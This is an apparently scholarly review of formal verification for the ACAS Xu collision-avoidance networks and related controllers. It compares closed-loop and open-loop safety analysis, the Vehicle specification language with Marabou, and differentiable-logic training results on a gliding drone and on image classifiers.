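The safety properties and the agreement tests both check one advisory at a time. Avoiding a collision takes a sequence of advisories, each of which affects where the aircraft will be when the network gives the next one. The ten properties are called open-loop because they leave out the aircraft's motion, which a closed-loop analysis includes.

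φ3 illustrates the difference. At 1,000 feet per second, a strong turn takes about 4.4 seconds to move the ownship 500 feet to the side. Two aircraft approaching at a combined 2,000 feet per second cover almost 9,000 feet in that time. The advisories that could prevent this collision therefore come when the aircraft are at least that far apart, but φ3 tests distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet.

The other properties leave large gaps too. When the aircraft are at the same altitude, the system uses the five networks for τ = 0. Only φ1 to φ4 apply to four of these networks, and the boxes for those properties together cover about 0.02% of the input range. A network can satisfy all four properties and still behave in any way in the rest of the range.

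Averaging the scores can also make the system advise COC with an intruder straight ahead, which φ3 is meant to prevent, even if the network provably satisfies φ3. Suppose the sensors leave two equally likely states, both inside the φ3 box. COC scores 0.5 in each. Weak left scores 0.4 and weak right 0.9 in one state, and these scores are swapped in the other. The remaining advisories score 0.9 in both. COC does not have the lowest score in either state, so φ3 holds in both. But the averages are 0.5 for COC, 0.65 for each weak turn and 0.9 for the rest, so COC has the lowest average and the system advises it.

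Bak and Tran looked for collisions directly. They made assumptions that favour the system: the intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory immediately. A collision here means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

Their method works backwards from the collision:

1. It divides all possible collision states into small regions.
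2. For each region, it computes exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. It runs the networks on those earlier states, with positions, speeds and headings rounded to a grid, and keeps only the states where the network gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. It repeats this, second by second. If it gets back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete path from a safe start to a collision. If no earlier states remain, that collision region is unreachable.

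Rounding leaves finitely many inputs to check, so the program can run the network on each one. But the rounded system is slightly different from the real one. When the rounded system was unsafe, Bak and Tran used finer and finer rounding until they found paths on which the original networks also allow a collision.

Bak and Tran checked for collisions only once per second, so their analysis may miss some. At a combined speed of 2,400 feet per second, two aircraft can pass through the danger zone between checks. The collisions the analysis found are still real failures of the networks under these ideal conditions. With stricter limits on the ownship's speed, Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe.

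A retrained network that agreed perfectly with the originals would reproduce these collisions. High but imperfect agreement doesn't establish safety either. An encounter that starts 60,760 feet apart and closes at 1,000 feet per second involves about 61 advisories. If advisories differed from the originals independently of one another, 26% of such encounters would contain at least one changed advisory at 99.5% agreement, and 91% would at 96.1% agreement.

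In practice, changes in advisories are not independent, because nearby states tend to get the same advisory, and many changes are harmless or helpful. But one changed advisory can change all the later ones, because it moves the aircraft to a different position and affects which of the 45 networks gives the next advisory. The effect on collisions therefore has to be measured over whole encounters.

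*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) tries to prove safety by following the system forwards. It divides the possible starting states into regions and computes bounds on where the aircraft can go from each. It reports sound guarantees for the neural-network version of ACAS Xu but not a complete proof that the system is safe. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed the closed-loop problem as a benchmark for verifiers because most work on these networks is open-loop.

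Retrained networks and networks with a self-correcting layer could both go through the same analysis, because Bak and Tran's method only needs to run the networks, whatever their weights or architecture. Simulation is an easier first step. Julian and colleagues compared their original networks with the table over 10 million simulated encounters, and repeating that test before and after retraining would show whether the changed advisories cause more or fewer collisions.

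## Using one specification for both the loss and the Marabou query

A retraining experiment needs each property both as a loss and as a verification query. Researchers usually write both by hand, and mistakes are easy to make. One earlier paper lists a speed limit of 60 feet per second as a minimum instead of a maximum, and another prints headings beyond π. If the loss and the query differ, the network is trained towards one property while the verifier checks another.

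In the Vehicle language, the user writes the property only once. The compiler turns it into a training loss for TensorFlow, queries for Marabou, and code for Agda (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, *Vehicle*, 2024). Agda is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. A user can combine Marabou's result with an Agda proof about the larger system that contains the network.

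### φ3 in Vehicle

Vehicle's own tutorial uses ACAS Xu as an example. In the same style, φ3 looks roughly like this:

```
@network
acasXu : Input -> Output

normalise : Input -> Input
normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i - midpoint ! i) / width ! i

headOn : Input -> Bool
headOn x =
  1500 <= x ! distance <= 1800 and
  -0.06 <= x ! direction <= 0.06 and
  3.10 <= x ! heading and
  980 <= x ! ownSpeed and
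  960 <= x ! intruderSpeed

notClear : Output -> Bool
notClear y =
  y ! weakLeft < y ! coc or y ! weakRight < y ! coc or
  y ! strongLeft < y ! coc or y ! strongRight < y ! coc

@property
phi3 : Bool
phi3 = forall x . inRange x and headOn x =>
         notClear (acasXu (normalise x))
```

The expression `x ! distance` picks the distance out of the five inputs. The last lines state that for every input within the general range and the head-on box, COC must not have the lowest score. (The listing leaves out the lines that number the inputs and outputs and give each input's range.)

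All the limits are in feet, radians and feet per second, so an aviation expert can check them without knowing how the network scales its inputs. The scaling has its own line, `normalise`. Suppose the network expects each input minus the midpoint of its range, divided by the width of the range. The compiler then works out these limits for Marabou:

| Input | Limits in the specification | Limits in the query |
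|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.4753 to −0.4704 |
| Direction | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| Heading | 3.10 to π | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| Ownship speed | 980 to 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Intruder speed | 960 to 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

It also negates the property, which for φ3 gives a single query.

For training, the compiler splits the same specification into input conditions, which determine where to draw samples, and an output condition, which it translates into a loss using the differentiable logic the user selects. With DL2, the "or" in φ3 becomes a product of four penalties, as it does for φ2. The user still writes the training loop and the prediction loss.

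φ3 is easy to translate because its output condition doesn't mention the inputs. Daggitt and colleagues' own example is harder. A car's controller receives the current and previous readings of a position sensor, p and q, in metres. It outputs a change in velocity, y, and the property requires

−1.25 < y + 2p − q < 1.25

whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25. The network receives the scaled readings a = (p + 4)/8 and b = (q + 4)/8, so the compiler substitutes p = 8a − 4 and q = 8b − 4. The middle term becomes y + 16a − 8b − 4. A violation can occur on either side, which makes two queries, both with a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625:

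- y + 16a − 8b ≥ 5.25
- y + 16a − 8b ≤ 2.75

Neither query looks much like the original property, and a reader would have trouble noticing a wrong number in one of them.

### Mismatches that remain

Vehicle prevents the loss and the query from using different limits, units or comparisons, even for limits that the written property leaves out. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, for example, list φ3 with no upper limit on the heading or on either speed. Training code and a verifier might use different values for these missing limits, but in the listing above `inRange` sets the same limits for both.

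The compiler also negates the property, which users of VNN-LIB have to do themselves, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out. The compiler applies the rules of the differentiable logic too, which people can mix up. For example, a table in the 2025 framework paper by Flinkow and colleagues swaps two of DL2's rules, giving "and" as a product and "or" as a sum.

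Vehicle also converts Marabou's counterexamples back into the original units, so an engineer can see which encounter went wrong. It stores a fingerprint of the network file with each result. If someone retrains the network after the proof, the fingerprint no longer matches and Agda rejects the old result.

Sharing one specification does not catch mistakes in the specification itself. If the user enters 60 as the minimum intruder speed in φ2, training and verification will both use the wrong box, and Marabou may prove a property that nobody wanted. If the loss and the query were translated separately, a mismatch between them might expose the error. The compiler also cannot check whether the midpoints and widths in `normalise` are the ones the network was trained with.

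A Vehicle loss is still a point loss and has all the weaknesses of one. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the loss and the queries are logically equivalent "in some general sense", but they write that guaranteeing the property through training is still an open problem.

The last gap is between the network Marabou checks and the one that runs. Vehicle ignores rounding, as most proofs do. Someone also has to convert the trained network to the ONNX file format before verification, a step that Cordeiro and colleagues describe as largely manual and unverified. ONNX doesn't specify the order of additions, which can change the result because of rounding.

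Vehicle can express only the linear conditions that Marabou can check. All ten ACAS Xu properties are linear. Wu and colleagues write that Vehicle uses Marabou by default because it accepts a wider range of queries than more specialised verifiers. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) describes a newer compiler that produces queries in VNN-LIB 2.0. As verifiers adopt that version, users could check the same specification with one of the programs that decided every original ACAS Xu query.

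### No direct study of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu would be an obvious test for this method, and *The Vehicle Tutorial* (Daggitt, Kokke and Komendantskaya, 2023) opens with it as an example of a specification. But a literature search found no study that trains the ACAS Xu networks with a loss from Vehicle, or from any other differentiable logic, and reports what Marabou then proves. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist. In the closest work, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues trained with DL2 and certified 3 of 36 cases, but with the verifier ERAN, and Muraro used Marabou, but trained on corrected examples and a simpler system.

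Flinkow and colleagues say in the framework paper that they chose a different system because the ACAS Xu training data are not public. The experiment is harder without these data but still possible, since it could use oracle labels, as Boetius and colleagues did.

Flinkow and colleagues chose a controller for a small gliding drone modelled on the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber. Like an ACAS Xu network, the controller has only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning, and engineers can state what it must do across whole regions of the input space. The properties also leave the controller some freedom, just as φ3 rules out COC without specifying a turn. Unlike an ACAS Xu network, the controller outputs a single number instead of choosing among advisories.

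### The gliding drone

The drone should glide down along the straight line y = −x. Its controller takes six inputs: two velocities, the pitch rate, the pitch angle and the two coordinates of the drone's position. It shifts the drone's centre of mass to a position between 0.181 and 0.193. Higher values pitch the drone down and lower ones pitch it up.

Flinkow and colleagues trained networks with DL2 and several fuzzy logics, in which truth values range from 0 to 1. They then tested the networks with a gradient attack. The table shows the share of test inputs for which the attack found no violation. "Best fuzzy logic" means the one with the highest share.

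| Property | No property loss | DL2 | Best fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | 34.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Close to the line: moderate output | 0% | 95.3% | 85.9% |
| Just above the line, diving fast: pitch up | 0% | 95.3% | 92.2% |
| Similar inputs give similar outputs | 0% | 71.9% | 93.8% |

All these percentages are multiples of 1/64, so there were probably 64 test inputs, and the three-point gap in the third row is a difference of two inputs. These test results don't prove that a network satisfies the property for every input. The improvement over ordinary training is too large to be chance, but the typical prediction error also rose, from 3% of the output range to between 6% and 18%.

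The Marabou results come from *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* by Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025). They trained small networks, with 11 ReLUs in three layers, to imitate a conventional controller, using 216 examples from nine simulated flights of 24 control steps each. They trained one network normally and another adversarially. In each epoch of adversarial training, the program searched near every training input for the point where the output changed fastest and added that rate of change to the loss. They also checked networks trained with DL2 and with Gödel logic, a fuzzy logic that uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or".

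The properties were written in Vehicle, with a distance y\* from the line as an adjustable threshold. For the first two properties, a lower threshold is better because the guarantee then starts closer to the line. The table gives the lowest threshold at which Marabou proved each of them.

| Property | Ordinary | Adversarial | DL2 | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At least y\* above the line: pitch down | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
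| 2. At least y\* below the line: pitch up | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 3. Within y\* of the line, at a moderate angle: moderate output | never | never | – | – |
| 4. Up to y\* above the line, diving fast: pitch up | always | always | always | always |

Training made a difference only on Property 1. Gödel logic did best, but DL2 did no better than adversarial training, which doesn't use the property. The DL2 and Gödel networks were trained for a threshold of 2, so even the best result is far from the goal. Kessler and colleagues write that thresholds this wide are useless in practice.

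Some of the proofs may be vacuous. The specification limits the inputs to the range of the training data, in which x goes up to 41.7. In another experiment in the same paper, the drone starts at heights of up to 4.29. If that is also about the greatest height in the training data, no permitted input is more than 46 above the line, and the ordinary network satisfies property 1 at 46 only because there are no inputs to check. The identical values of 42 for property 2 suggest that those proofs are vacuous too.

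Marabou proved Property 4 for every network, including the one with ordinary training, but when Flinkow and colleagues tested their own ordinary network on what appears to be the same property, it failed on every random sample. The two groups may have used different networks or limits. Or the training data may contain no fast dives, which would leave the input region empty and make the property true of any network. Using the verifier to search for a single input that meets the conditions would show whether the region is empty, and the same check would have exposed most of the out-of-range headings in Muraro's boxes.

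Kessler and colleagues give only the thresholds, so it is unclear whether Marabou found counterexamples below them or ran out of time. They say they did not fully investigate the DL2 and Gödel networks because of unresolved problems with Marabou and differences in network structure.

A fifth property concerns small changes to each training input. The loss for adversarial training limits how fast the output may change with distance from the input, but the Marabou query could not include that distance, so it allowed a fixed change. At one setting, the query lets the output change by 0.01, a million times more than the corresponding rate limit would allow. Marabou proved this weaker property around 17.0% of the training inputs for the ordinary network and 23.9% for the adversarial one. For the largest boxes around the inputs, the ordinary network's queries timed out at three of the four tolerances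 before Marabou had covered 100 inputs, while all of the adversarial network's queries finished. Adversarial training seems to have made the network easier to verify as well as slightly more robust.

The loss and the query differed for the DL2 and Gödel networks too. "Above the line" relates two input variables, which a box with fixed limits can't express. Flinkow and colleagues' training program accepts only boxes, so they trained on boxes around individual input points, whereas Marabou checked the whole region above the line. Vehicle is meant to prevent this kind of mismatch, but their losses came from a separate program. Vehicle's method for generating losses was still unfinished when they wrote the framework paper.

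Kessler and colleagues also simulated whole flights with CORA, a tool that computes bounds on where the drone can go. Starting from a range of heights, the adversarial network provably brought the drone within 2 of the line after 20 seconds, and the ordinary network did not. So a controller can do well over a whole flight even when Marabou can prove almost nothing useful about its individual outputs. Conversely, ACAS Xu networks that satisfy the properties may still allow collisions.

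### Differentiable logic and Marabou on images

The clearest measurements of what Marabou can prove after training with a differentiable logic come from image classifiers. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The property required the correct digit's score to stay at 3 or above when every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by up to 0.4. They gave Marabou 30 seconds for each of 500 test images, and also tested smaller pixel changes. Each entry shows for how many images Marabou proved the property, out of those it decided.

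| Largest pixel change | No property loss | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 195 of 391 | 495 of 496 | 498 of 499 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 444 | 384 of 413 | 368 of 397 |
| 0.3 | 0 of 500 | 183 of 331 | 157 of 301 |
| 0.4 | 0 of 500 | 73 of 356 | 27 of 293 |

Training with either logic clearly helped. But for changes of size 0.4, the size used in training, Marabou proved the property for only 73 of the 500 images with DL2, refuted it for 283 and timed out on 144. A gradient attack on the same network had found no violations. The networks did much better on smaller changes, which suggests training on a somewhat larger box than the one to be verified. For ACAS Xu, that would mean extending the φ3 box slightly beyond its published limits.

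The choice of logic can matter more than it did here. In their 2026 paper, Flinkow and colleagues report that Marabou proved the clothing-and-footwear property for 87.2% of images after training with Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), the logic with the smooth minimum, compared with 31.0% after training with DL2. On a digit property with no "and" or "or", the rates were 93.4% with QLL and 24.2% with DL2, so part of the advantage must come from something other than the smooth minimum, perhaps from a loss that keeps falling below zero after the property holds.

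In both studies, the researchers used Vehicle only to produce the Marabou queries and computed the losses with their own code. The studies show that training a network on a formula can help Marabou prove that the network satisfies it, but they don't test Vehicle's translation of one specification into both a loss and a query.

It is also uncertain how far the image results carry over to ACAS Xu, because the boxes are so different. A change of up to 0.1 per pixel allows each pixel at most a fifth of its range. With 784 pixels, the box fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of all possible images, or about one part in 10⁵⁴⁸. The φ2 box fills one part in 5,000 of its input range and includes every direction and heading. (The φ3 box is narrower than the image boxes in most of its inputs, but it has only five of them.)

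An image box also has a labelled example at its centre. Ordinary training already pushes the network towards the right answer there, and the property only requires the same answer a short distance away. The ACAS Xu boxes contain almost no training inputs, and the best advisory can vary within the φ2 box.

Success also means something different for ACAS Xu than for images. Each image is a separate query, so a logic can score 87% while failing on the other 13%. An ACAS Xu property has one box per network, and a single counterexample in it is a failure. If the φ2 box were cut into 100 pieces and Marabou proved 87 of them, φ2 would still be unproved for that network. Timeouts should be rarer for ACAS Xu because input splitting works on its boxes and not on images, but training has to remove every violation.
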